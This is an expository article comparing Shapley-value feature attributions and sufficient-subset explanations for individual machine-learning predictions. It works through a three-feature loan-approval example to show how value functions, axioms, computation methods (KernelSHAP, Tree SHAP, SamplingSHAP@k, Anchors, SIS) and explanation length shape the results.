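# Shapley-Value Feature Attributions and Sufficient-Subset Explanations: Where They Agree and How They Diverge with Explanation Length

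## What does each kind of explanation tell you about a prediction?

Shapley-value feature attributions and sufficient-subset explanations are two ways of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A model is a function fitted to past data. Its inputs are features, such as a person's income, a word in a text or a pixel in an image, and its output is the prediction, such as a diagnosis, a price or a loan decision. For a simple model, the formula shows what each feature does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that tree ensembles and neural networks, the most widely used types, involve too many operations for this. An explanation method supplies a summary instead. A feature attribution gives every feature a score. A sufficient subset is a set of features, preferably a small one, that is enough to determine the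 prediction.

Shapley-value attributions and sufficient-subset explanations are both local, meaning that they explain a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Local and global explanations can differ greatly, because a feature that affects most predictions may have no effect on a particular one.

The example from here on is a small lending model with three yes-or-no features: high income (I), high savings (S) and no past default on a debt (D). The model approves a loan if income is high, or if savings are high and there is no past default, written "I or (S and D)". The applicant has all three features, so the model approves the loan.

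### Scores, or a set that settles the matter

One way to explain the approval is to give I, S and D each a score. These scores are usually Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. SHAP, a widely used software tool and family of methods, estimates these values for model predictions. A positive score means that learning the feature's value raised the output on average, and a negative score means that it lowered the output. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction, so a reader can see how much of that difference to attribute to income and how much to savings.

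The other explanation is that high income alone is enough for approval. The model approves any applicant with a high income, whatever their savings and record. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats this kind of explanation as the answer to a "Why?" question: if the selected features take these values, the prediction follows. Each feature is either in the set or out of it. A prediction can have more than one such set. High savings and a clean record are also enough for this applicant's approval, so the explanation does not mean that the model would have refused the same person on a low income.

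Both explanations describe what drives the model's prediction, not whether people with high incomes repay their loans. The causes of repayment are a separate question, which is much harder to answer from observed data.

### What the model does when some features are unknown

Measuring what savings contributed requires comparing the model's output with savings known and with savings unknown. We can check that income is enough to determine the decision only if we know what happens when savings and past defaults are unknown. Like most models, the lending model needs all its inputs to return an output, so running it doesn't directly show what happens when some are unknown.

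Both methods therefore start by building a second function out of the model. Pick a set S of features, a "coalition" in the vocabulary of game theory. Keep those features at the applicant's values and remove the rest. The value function v(S) is the number that the model outputs, or can be expected to output, in that situation. Chen and colleagues offer the picture of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up: v(S) is the profit when group S comes to work. (The letter S does double duty in the loan example. Braces mark a list of particular features, so v({S}) is the value when only savings are known, while v(S) without braces refers to any coalition.)

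"Removing" a feature can mean different things. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, using about a dozen approaches. Most work with Shapley values uses one of three of these approaches.

The simplest way to fill in the missing features is to copy their values from a fixed baseline applicant. Each v(S) is then exact and takes one run of the model, but it depends on which baseline the analyst picks. Suppose the baseline applicant has low income, low savings and a past default. When only the real applicant's high savings are known, the model refuses, so v({S}) = 0. If the same baseline applicant had no past default, v({S}) would be 1, because high savings and no default are enough for approval. Chen and colleagues give a similar case with a linear model that records gender as 0 or 1 and a baseline of all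 zeros. Being male gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent.

Independent draws from the data avoid relying on a single reference case. The analyst samples other applicants, combines their values for the missing features with the kept values, and averages the model's outputs. The draws are independent in that they ignore the values of the kept features, and the result is called the marginal version of v. This amounts to averaging over many baselines and needs only some rows of data. The drawback is that some of the resulting combinations describe people who could hardly exist, such as someone with a very low weight and a very high body mass index.

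Conditional draws take the missing values only from people who share the kept ones, so the combinations stay realistic, but these draws are much harder to make. If the kept feature is a height of 5.879 feet, as in an example from Chen and colleagues, the data will contain few people of exactly that height, perhaps only the person whose prediction is being explained. In practice, the analyst has to fit another model of how the features are related. Conditional draws can also give a feature credit for the influence of related features. In a mortality model that did not use body mass index, conditional Shapley values still gave that feature high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the predictions.

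The last two conventions can give different values for the same model and applicant. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes, and 80% of those have high savings, compared with 20% of the others. Half of all applicants have no past default, regardless of income and savings. We fix only the applicant's high savings and sample the other features. With independent draws, half the sampled people have high incomes and half of the rest have no past default, so v({S}) = 3/4. With conditional draws, we sample only people with high savings, 80% of whom have high incomes. Half of the other 20% have no past default, so v({S}) = 9/10.

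Practice is divided between conditional and marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Covert and colleagues recorded in 2020 that the SHAP software used the marginal version by default. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether one wants to learn which inputs the model's formula uses, which calls for marginal draws, or which information its output depends on, which calls for conditional draws. That seems right, and it means that a "SHAP score" is not fully specified until one knows how the missing features were filled in, as the title of *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests. How much the choice matters varies with the data. When Covert and colleagues explained 256 predictions of a census income model under several conventions, fixed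 default values gave very different scores from the rest, while marginal draws and an approximation to conditional draws gave fairly similar scores.

Sufficient subsets also depend on how missing features are handled. The strict kind involves no draws, because the prediction must hold whatever values the missing features take. Looser kinds involve the same options for setting those values. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) has one version that sets missing features to a baseline and a robust version that lets them vary. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) uses conditional draws and requires the prediction to hold with high probability. *MiSS* (2026), a method for models that classify three-dimensional scans, explicitly limits its guarantee to the chosen way of perturbing the input and the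 chosen threshold.

### The loan example in eight numbers

In the running example, we assume that all eight combinations of high or low income, high or low savings, and past default or no past default are equally common among applicants. The three features are then independent, so marginal and conditional draws give the same answer and the dispute between them does not affect the example. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, so v(S) is the share of approvals among applicants who match ours on the kept features.

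| Features kept | Combinations still possible | Approved | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| {I} | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| {S} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {D} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {I, S} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {I, D} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {S, D} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {I, S, D} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing known, five of the eight combinations are approved: the four with high income, and the one with low income, high savings and no default. With savings known to be high, three of the four remaining combinations are approved, because only low income with a past default leads to refusal. The fraction is the same for {D}, where only low income with low savings leads to refusal.

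Both explanations can be read from this table. The Shapley scores for I, S and D must add up to 3/8, the difference between the prediction for this applicant, 1, and the average prediction, 5/8. The sufficient subsets are the coalitions where v equals 1, which are those that contain I and those that contain both S and D. For a yes-or-no model like this one, the value v of a coalition is the probability that the approval stands when only the features in that coalition are kept. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, prove the general form of this statement and conclude that the value function used to compute Shapley values is a measure of sufficiency.

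This reading of v(S) depends on the model giving a yes-or-no output. If the model returned a credit score between 300 and 850, v(S) would be an average score, and no particular value would show that S settles the prediction. One would first have to define how much the score must change to count as a different prediction. Watson and colleagues suggest that people often care about a cut-off anyway: a loan applicant is more likely to ask why her score is below, say, 700 than why it is exactly what it is.

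### Where explanation length comes in

An explanation with three features doesn't need shortening, but many models have dozens of features, and an image has thousands of pixels. Someone therefore has to choose the explanation length, k, which is the maximum number of features an explanation can include.

A score-based method scores every feature, sorts the features by score, and shows the first k, called the top-k set. The waterfall plot in SHAP displays at most 10 features by default and groups together those with scores smallest in magnitude. It sorts by magnitude, ignoring the sign, so a feature that counted heavily against approval will appear near the top. Sorting by signed score would put the same feature near the bottom, so the two rules can produce different top-k sets from identical scores. Under either rule, k is applied after the features are scored, so a feature's score is the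 same at k = 2 as at k = 10.

For sufficient subsets, k limits the search itself. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) poses the problem as deciding whether a sufficient subset within a given size exists. For the loan applicant, one exists even at k = 1, because {I} is sufficient. A second applicant has low income, high savings and no past default. The model approves this loan too, but only savings and default record together guarantee approval, so there is no sufficient subset at k = 1. One alternative is to report the best k-subset, which is the set of k features with the highest v. Covert and colleagues list methods that search for this set at a length the user chooses. For the second applicant, the best single feature is S or D, each with v = 3/4, so an explanation using either one alone would be wrong a quarter of the time.

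Logic alone gives a reason to limit the size of sufficient subsets, since the set of all features is always sufficient and naming it explains nothing. Beyond that, researchers who study sufficient subsets mostly assume that brevity is valuable without arguing for it. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) calls it a typical assumption that smaller sets are more useful.

The assumption has some support from studies of people. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments in which 600 recruits were asked whether they found explanations easy to follow. The explanations varied in length, among other things. Covert and colleagues cite a later study in which longer explanations took more time and effort and sometimes kept readers from the right conclusion. They also cite psychological research in which people were more satisfied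 with explanations that named fewer causes. Satisfaction is weaker evidence than understanding, because people can be pleased with an explanation that misleads them.

In the United States, lenders must give the principal reasons when they turn an applicant down. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that duty, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The comment covers refusals and other adverse decisions, so it would not apply to the approval in the running example, but it shows that values of k as low as 4 matter in practice.

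Short explanations also have drawbacks. *Incremental XAI* (2024) describes using fewer features as the most common way to make explanations easier to follow, but warns that this limits what an explanation can express and that oversimplified explanations erode trust. At k = 1, the loan applicant reads "high income" and doesn't learn that high savings and a clean record would have secured the loan without a high income.

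## How does the Shapley value turn a game into feature scores?

The company in the previous section, whose profit depends on which employees turn up, is a cooperative game. Such a game consists of a set of players N and a value function v. If all the players cooperate, they earn v(N) and must then divide it. They can do this in infinitely many ways, but in 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a few conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one division meets them. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

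To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players and v(S) as what a coalition S earns. A coalition with no members earns nothing in a game, but the lending model approves 5/8 of applicants when no features are known. The Shapley value therefore divides v(N) − v(∅) among the features, where ∅ is the empty coalition. For the loan applicant, this difference is the 3/8 found earlier.

A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when the feature joins. The Shapley value of feature i, written φᵢ, is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions that lack it:

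φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n things. The weight on S is the share of all n! orders in which the members of S come first, then feature i, then the remaining n − |S| − 1 features. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the remaining features in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The formula therefore gives the same scores as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging each feature's contribution.

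### The loan example in full

Three features can arrive in six orders. In each, v starts at 5/8 and ends at 1.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Savings add | No default adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, S, D | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| I, D, S | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| S, I, D | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| S, D, I | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| D, I, S | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| D, S, I | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Average | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

In the order S, D, I, high savings raise v from 5/8 to 3/4, and the clean record raises it to 1. Income then adds nothing, because approval is already certain. Income therefore gets only 5/24 out of the total of 3/8, although it alone is enough for approval. The three scores sum to 9/24, which is 3/8.

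Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, derive Shapley values differently, by splitting v into interactions. The interaction of a set of features is what the set contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. Income alone contributes 3/8 and savings alone contribute 1/8, but together they raise v by only 3/8, so their interaction is −1/8. Income and the clean record also have an interaction of −1/8. Savings and the clean record contribute 1/8 each alone and 3/8 together, so their interaction is +1/8. The interaction of all three is −1/8. Each interaction is divided equally among its features, so income gets 3/8 − 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/24 = 5/24. A feature's score therefore combines its separate effect with its shares of overlaps and synergies, without showing how much comes from each.

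### The axioms

Four conditions, or axioms, single out the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that this makes scores easier to compare across predictions and models.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score, as savings and the clean record do here.
- **Null player.** A feature that never changes v gets a score of 0.
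- **Additivity.** If we add two games together, each player's scores add too. When a lender averages the outputs of two models, the score for income is the average of income's scores in the two models.

Shapley's own list had three axioms, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records, because his version of efficiency also covered null players.

The interactions show why the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Any game is a sum of simple games, one for each set of players, in which a coalition earns a fixed amount if it contains the whole set and nothing otherwise. In each simple game, the members of the set are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom force an equal split among the members. By additivity, each player's score in the full game must be the sum of its shares in the simple games.

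This proof relies heavily on additivity, which is also the hardest axiom to justify for explanations. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values as measures of importance in statistical models, objects that there is no clear reason for importance to be additive, especially when features interact. It also objects that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. For a single prediction, efficiency partly answers this second objection, because the score is a share of a known total, in the units of the model's output. The objection still has some force, because income's score in the table is 5/24, but income adds 3/8, 1/4 or 0 depending on the order, and never 5/24.

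### From game theory to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned to game theory because simpler methods failed on redundant features. Those methods dropped one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Dropping either value from "1 OR 1" leaves the result at 1, so such a method would find both values irrelevant. It would also give all three of the loan applicant's features a score of 0, because any two of them still guarantee approval. The Shapley value avoids this problem by considering every subset. Knowing either value in "1 OR 1" raises the expected result from 3/4 to 1, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/8.

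In earlier work, the two researchers had retrained the model on each subset of features. Their 2010 method instead kept the model fixed and averaged its output over the missing features' values, treating all combinations as equally likely, as the loan example does. They kept the assumption of uniform, independent features in a 2014 follow-up paper.

Three years later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a constant plus one score per feature. They showed that six existing methods have this form, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the case being explained. They then set three requirements. The constant and the scores must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get 0. The third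 requirement, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. They concluded that only Shapley values meet all three, so any other method of this form must sometimes break at least one.

Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out a gap in this argument in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. Lundberg and Lee had wrongly dropped symmetry from the list of requirements as redundant. For example, if we score features by their contributions in one fixed order, such as S, D, I, the loan applicant's savings get 1/8, the clean record 1/4 and income 0. These scores meet the three remaining requirements but are not Shapley values. The uniqueness result holds once symmetry is required again.

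### One theorem, many Shapley values

For a given v, Shapley's theorem guarantees that only one set of scores satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't help with choosing v. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe v as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined its values with conditional draws, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical, which amounts to using marginal draws.

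The choice changes the scores in the previous section's second population, where most people with high incomes also have high savings. The average approval rate there is 0.55, so our applicant's feature scores sum to 0.45. Both rows below use the same lending model.

| Missing features filled in by | Income | Savings | No default | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (marginal) draws | 0.258 | 0.133 | 0.058 | 0.45 |
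| Conditional draws | 0.233 | 0.183 | 0.033 | 0.45 |

Both rows satisfy all four axioms. Savings score higher with conditional draws because knowing that someone has high savings makes a high income more likely.

The axioms apply to the game v, not directly to the model. Suppose a second lender in this population approves everyone with a high income and ignores savings. With conditional draws, savings still get 0.15 of the 0.5 to be divided. This doesn't break the null-player axiom, because learning that savings are high raises the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0.8, so savings are not a null player in this game. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where conditional Shapley values gave non-zero scores to the seven of ten features that the model ignored.

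Sundararajan and Najmi also describe an extreme case in which a patient's value for every feature is unique in the data. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so conditional draws from that data give all the features equal scores, whatever the model does. They prefer to fill in missing features from a fixed baseline, though someone still has to choose it. For that version, they prove a uniqueness theorem in which the axioms apply to the model itself, with extra conditions such as requiring that the scores not depend on whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

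### Why the top scores need not form the best set

None of the four axioms involves the explanation length k or which set of k features has the highest v, so the k features with the largest Shapley values may not be that set. For example, suppose a model outputs a credit score, and two agencies' reports on the applicant contain the same good news. Knowing either report, or both, raises the expected score by 10 points. Steady employment adds 4 points whatever else is known. The reports share their 10 points equally, so the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. The top two features are the two reports, which together are worth 10 points, but one report plus steady employment is worth 14.

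Methods that choose a set directly have no matching theorem. Covert and colleagues found that these methods satisfy counterparts of symmetry and the null-player axiom, but apparently not of efficiency or additivity, and that the properties they do satisfy don't single out one method. For importance across a whole dataset, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can give non-zero importance to irrelevant variables, which makes them a poor basis for selecting features.

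### Computing the scores

The direct method is to compute v for every coalition and apply the formula. This requires 8 values of v for three features, about a million for 20, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ for 61, the number of features in one of the credit datasets discussed below. Each value may be an average over many runs of the model.

**Permutation sampling** uses a random selection of orders instead of all of them. It works as follows:

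1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features known and add them in that order, recording how much v changes at each step.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average each feature's recorded changes.

The estimates are right on average, and their spread shows how precise they are. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many samples.

Lundberg and Lee's **KernelSHAP** finds the scores by regression. It predicts the value of each coalition as a constant plus the scores of the coalition's members, and chooses the scores that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors. A coalition of s features out of n has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a one-feature coalition gets 70 times the weight of a five-feature coalition. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must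 be exact for both. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best-fitting scores are the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions.

In the loan example, the six coalitions between empty and full have equal weights, and the regression gives 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24 as before. The regression predicts 5/8 + 5/24 = 5/6 for income alone and 19/24 for savings with a clean record, but v is 1 for both. Adding up the scores therefore wouldn't show that either subset is sufficient.

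KernelSHAP generally needs fewer model evaluations than permutation sampling, but each estimate takes more arithmetic. In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Tsepenekas and colleagues (2024) ran both methods to the same precision on four credit datasets. KernelSHAP used 33% to 58% fewer model evaluations but was still slower on three of the four.

**Tree SHAP** avoids sampling when the model is a decision tree or a sum of trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simple way to compute v(S) for one tree. At each split on a feature in S, the method follows the branch that matches the applicant. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Suppose the lending model is a tree that splits on income, then savings, then past default. If only high savings is known and all combinations are equally common,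 half the weight goes to the high-income branch, which ends in approval. The other half follows the high-savings branch and divides equally at the past-default split, where one branch ends in approval, so v({S}) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Doing this for every coalition would still take exponential time. The fast version sends all coalitions down the tree at once and tracks what proportion of them reaches each branch, separately for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size. The running time is proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. Additivity allows the algorithm to handle each tree separately and add up the results. Lundberg and colleagues checked it against full enumeration on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. For their kidney-disease data, with 333 features, they estimated that sampling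 methods would need almost two days of processor time to get comparably stable scores.

Tree SHAP is exact only for its own version of v, which depends on how the tree is laid out. In the population where savings and income are correlated, the tree that splits on income first gives v({S}) = 3/4, the same as independent draws. A tree that splits on savings first can make the same decisions but gives 9/10, the same as conditional draws, because its training cases with high savings mostly had high incomes. Lundberg and colleagues also provide an option that enforces independence using a set of background cases.

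Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard for models in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Trees are an exception, and so are linear models if the draws are marginal. A feature's score in a linear model is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. By additivity, a similar shortcut works for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions. Neural networks have no such general shortcut. Kariyappa and colleagues mention networks modified to produce exact Shapley values in a single pass, and separate models that learn to predict the values quickly but with no guarantee of accuracy.

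### Estimating only the top k

A lender that has to give four reasons for a refusal doesn't need a precise score for every feature. If a feature is clearly far above the cut-off for the top four, measuring it more precisely won't change the reasons given. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore borrow a technique from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines with as few plays as possible.

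Their most efficient method, SamplingSHAP@k, keeps a running estimate and a confidence interval for each feature's Shapley value. It finds the feature with the lowest lower limit among the k features with the highest estimates and the feature with the highest upper limit among the rest, then takes new samples for only those two. It stops when the second feature's upper limit is no more than a small tolerance ε above the first's lower limit. The method ranks features by signed value, so when the output is the model's refusal, the top features are those that contributed most towards refusal.

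The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every selected feature has a Shapley value no more than ε below the true kth highest and no omitted feature has a value more than ε above it. In an earlier version of the paper, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) required only the first condition, which would allow a method to leave out the highest-scoring feature. Features within ε of the kth highest value may be either selected or omitted. For the loan applicant at k = 2, savings and the clean record tie for second place, so either could appear beside income.

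The researchers tested the method on neural networks that had rejected credit applications, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. On the dataset with 61 features, sampling every feature to full precision took about 2.1 million model evaluations per explanation, while SamplingSHAP@k took about 52,000. On the other three datasets, SamplingSHAP@k reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of 15 to 29. Also putting the four features in the right order took about 102,000 evaluations on the 61-feature dataset.

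The confidence intervals behind the one-in-a-million figure rely on a normal approximation that may be poor so far out in the tail. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen v, which in these tests used one approved applicant as the baseline. It covers the Shapley ranking but not the value of the selected set. For example, for the applicant with two identical agency reports, SamplingSHAP@k at k = 2 would almost certainly return both reports, which together are worth 10 points, and leave out steady employment.

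## What makes a set of features sufficient, and how is a short one found?

Shapley values score features one by one, but sufficiency belongs to a whole set. A set S is sufficient if keeping its features at their values is enough to keep the prediction. Definitions differ in the values that they let the other features take. Write f for the model, x for the case being explained, and (x_S; z) for an input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. There are three main forms:

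- **Logical:** f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every possible z.
- **Probabilistic:** Pr[f(x_S; z) = f(x)] ≥ τ, where z comes from a chosen distribution and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The left-hand side is the probability of sufficiency.
- **Baseline:** f(x_S; b) = f(x) for one fixed reference case b.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* by Bassan, Eliav and Gur uses these three categories. It calls the logical form "robust" and often restricts z to inputs close to x. Létoffé and colleagues treat a numerical output as unchanged if it moves by no more than a chosen amount.

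A set that is logically sufficient over all inputs also passes the other two tests, but a set can pass those two without being logically sufficient. The table shows the results of all three tests for the loan applicant with high income (I), high savings (S) and no past default (D). Both baselines have low income and low savings.

| Features kept | Logical | Probabilistic, τ = 0.7 | Probabilistic, τ = 0.9 | Baseline with a past default | Baseline with no past default |
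|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {I} | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {S} | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| {D} | no | yes | no | no | no |
| {S, D} | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

High savings alone pass the probabilistic test at τ = 0.7 but not at τ = 0.9, and they pass against the second baseline but not the first.

The tests also give different results on real models. Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested sets produced by Anchors, a method described below, for a network that reads handwritten digits. The sets contained 9% of the pixels on average. In one test, an algorithm searched for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the prediction, and 97.5% of the sets passed. With random values for the other pixels, 91% passed, but with all the other pixels set to zero, only 16% did. The search could change each pixel by no more than 0.12, so passing it is much weaker than logical sufficiency over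 all images.

A logically sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so if {I} guarantees approval, {I, S} does too. A probabilistically sufficient set may become insufficient. For the second applicant, whose income is low, the probability of approval is 3/4 given only the high savings, but 1/2 given the income as well. At τ = 0.7, {S} is therefore sufficient for this applicant and {I, S} is not. This complicates the search for short explanations, because a set can be insufficient even when a smaller set inside it is sufficient.

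### Minimal, smallest, complete and best

People who ask for "the" sufficient subset may want any of four things:

- **A minimal sufficient subset** contains no smaller sufficient subset. The first applicant has two, {I} and {S, D}.
- **A smallest sufficient subset** has the fewest features of all. Only {I} qualifies.
- **All the minimal sufficient subsets** are {I} and {S, D} together.
- **The best k-subset** has the highest v among sets of k features, whether or not it is sufficient. At k = 2 all three pairs tie with v = 1. One of them is {I, S}, which isn't minimal, because income doesn't need the help of savings.

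*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) treats each minimal sufficient subset as a separate potential explanation, so a complete account would list them all. The list can be very long. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and an applicant meets all 20. Any 10 conditions guarantee approval and no 9 do, so the decision has 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets, all the same size.

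This multiplicity comes from explaining a single case. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers sets of features that determine the prediction for every input, and proves that only one such set is minimal. The main step shows that if two sets A and B each determine every prediction, so do the features they share. If inputs x and z agree on the shared features, a hybrid with x's values on A and z's values elsewhere matches x on A and z on B. The hybrid must therefore get the same prediction as both x and z, so their predictions are equal. The argument fails for a single applicant, because {S, D} determines the decision only when savings are high and the record is clean. For the lending model as a whole, the unique minimal set is all three features.

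### Deleting features one at a time

The simplest way to find an abductive explanation, which is a minimal subset in the logical sense, is by deletion:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Take one out and check whether the rest still guarantee the prediction.
3. If they do, leave it out. If they don't, put it back.
4. Repeat until every feature has had a turn.

With n features, this takes n checks. The result is minimal because a feature needed in a larger set is also needed in any smaller set inside it.

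The minimal set we find depends on the order in which we try to remove features. If we try income first, we can remove it because savings and the clean record still guarantee approval, and we end with {S, D}. If we start with savings or the clean record, we end with {I}. Four of the six possible orders give {I}, the smallest set, and the other two give {S, D}, which is twice as large.

Létoffé and colleagues describe a method that uses contrastive explanations to list every abductive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values were allowed to vary. For the first applicant, these are {I, S} and {I, D}. Someone with a clean record but low income and low savings would be refused, as would someone with high savings but low income and a past default. Every abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each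 contrastive explanation, because otherwise the features it leaves out could still change the prediction. The only minimal sets that do this are {I} and {S, D}. A feature is called relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, so all three features are relevant here.

Deletion's guarantee does not hold under the baseline test. Suppose a model approves applications in which two recorded addresses match, and the baseline applicant's addresses also match. Replacing only one address with the baseline's creates a mismatch, so deletion keeps both. But replacing both preserves the approval, so the empty set passes the test.

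### Anchors: short rules with high precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for probabilistically sufficient conditions that apply to as many cases as possible. An anchor is a rule A, such as "income is high", that is true of the case being explained. They judge it by two quantities:

- precision(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | A is true of z]
- coverage(A) = Pr[A is true of z]

The goal is to find the rule with the highest coverage among those with precision at least τ. In the loan example, {I} has precision 1 and coverage 1/2. {S, D} also has precision 1 but covers only 1/4 of applicants, so {I} is preferable. {S} has coverage 1/2 but precision of only 3/4.

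Trying every rule would take too long, so the search builds rules up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to everyone.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that is true of the case.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules from samples, and keep the 10 best.
4. If a rule's precision is above τ with enough confidence and its coverage is the highest so far, record it.
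5. Stop when no extension could beat the recorded rule's coverage.

As in SamplingSHAP@k, the sampling concentrates on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, and their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate.

Anchor rules become long when a case is close to the model's decision boundary. One model gave a person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction listed 9 of the 12 features. Such a rule is accurate but applies to hardly anyone else.

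In a study with 26 students, anchors made people more careful about predicting a model's output. After one explanation for the same income data, participants answered in only 43% of cases with anchors, compared with 89% with LIME, but their answers were correct 100% of the time with anchors and 68% with LIME. After two explanations, anchors no longer had an accuracy advantage on this dataset, with 87% of answers correct compared with 90% for LIME. On data about reoffending, accuracy was about 98% with both methods after one explanation, but after two it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME.

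The precision guarantee is itself probabilistic. Watson and colleagues ran Anchors on 100 credit applicants with a precision threshold of τ = 0.9 and settings that allow a 10% failure rate. The rules fell short of the threshold for 14% of applicants.

### Sufficient Input Subsets: several separate reasons

Anchors returns one rule per prediction. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, propose a method that can return several sets with no features in common. It applies when the model's output is above a cut-off, for example a predicted probability of 0.85. To hide a feature, the method replaces its value with the average in the data, so this is a baseline test. The procedure, called Sufficient Input Subsets or SIS, is as follows:

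1. Hide features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss leaves the output highest, until all are hidden.
2. Restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the output reaches the cut-off again. The restored features are the first sufficient subset.
3. Set those features aside and repeat the process with the rest, until the remaining features can't reach the cut-off on their own.

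Step 1 should continue until no features remain, because the output can fall below the cut-off and then recover as more features are removed, as in the address example. Working backwards also helps with pairs of features that matter only in combination, since a search that adds features one by one might never pick up either of them.

In one beer review that a model rated positively for aroma, the method found three separate groups of words, each enough for the rating. In the loan example, with the first baseline in the table, it finds both {I} and {S, D}. When minimal sets overlap, the method misses some of them. Suppose approval requires any two of three conditions and an applicant meets all three. There are three minimal pairs, but after the method sets one pair aside, only one condition remains and the search ends.

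Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a returned set drops the output below the cut-off. They also prove that the set is the smallest sufficient one that the backward search visited, though the search visits only a small fraction of all sets. If the model is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the first set returned is also guaranteed to have the highest output of any set of its size. The method returns nothing when the average input already reaches the cut-off, because the decision is then a default that no particular feature explains.

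The number of model runs needed to find each subset is proportional to the square of the number of features, which is manageable for a sentence but slow for a photograph.

### Learned selectors

To explain thousands of cases without a new search for each one, we can train a neural network to choose the features. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which does this for an explanation length k that the user sets. The network is trained to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the model's output, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the output.

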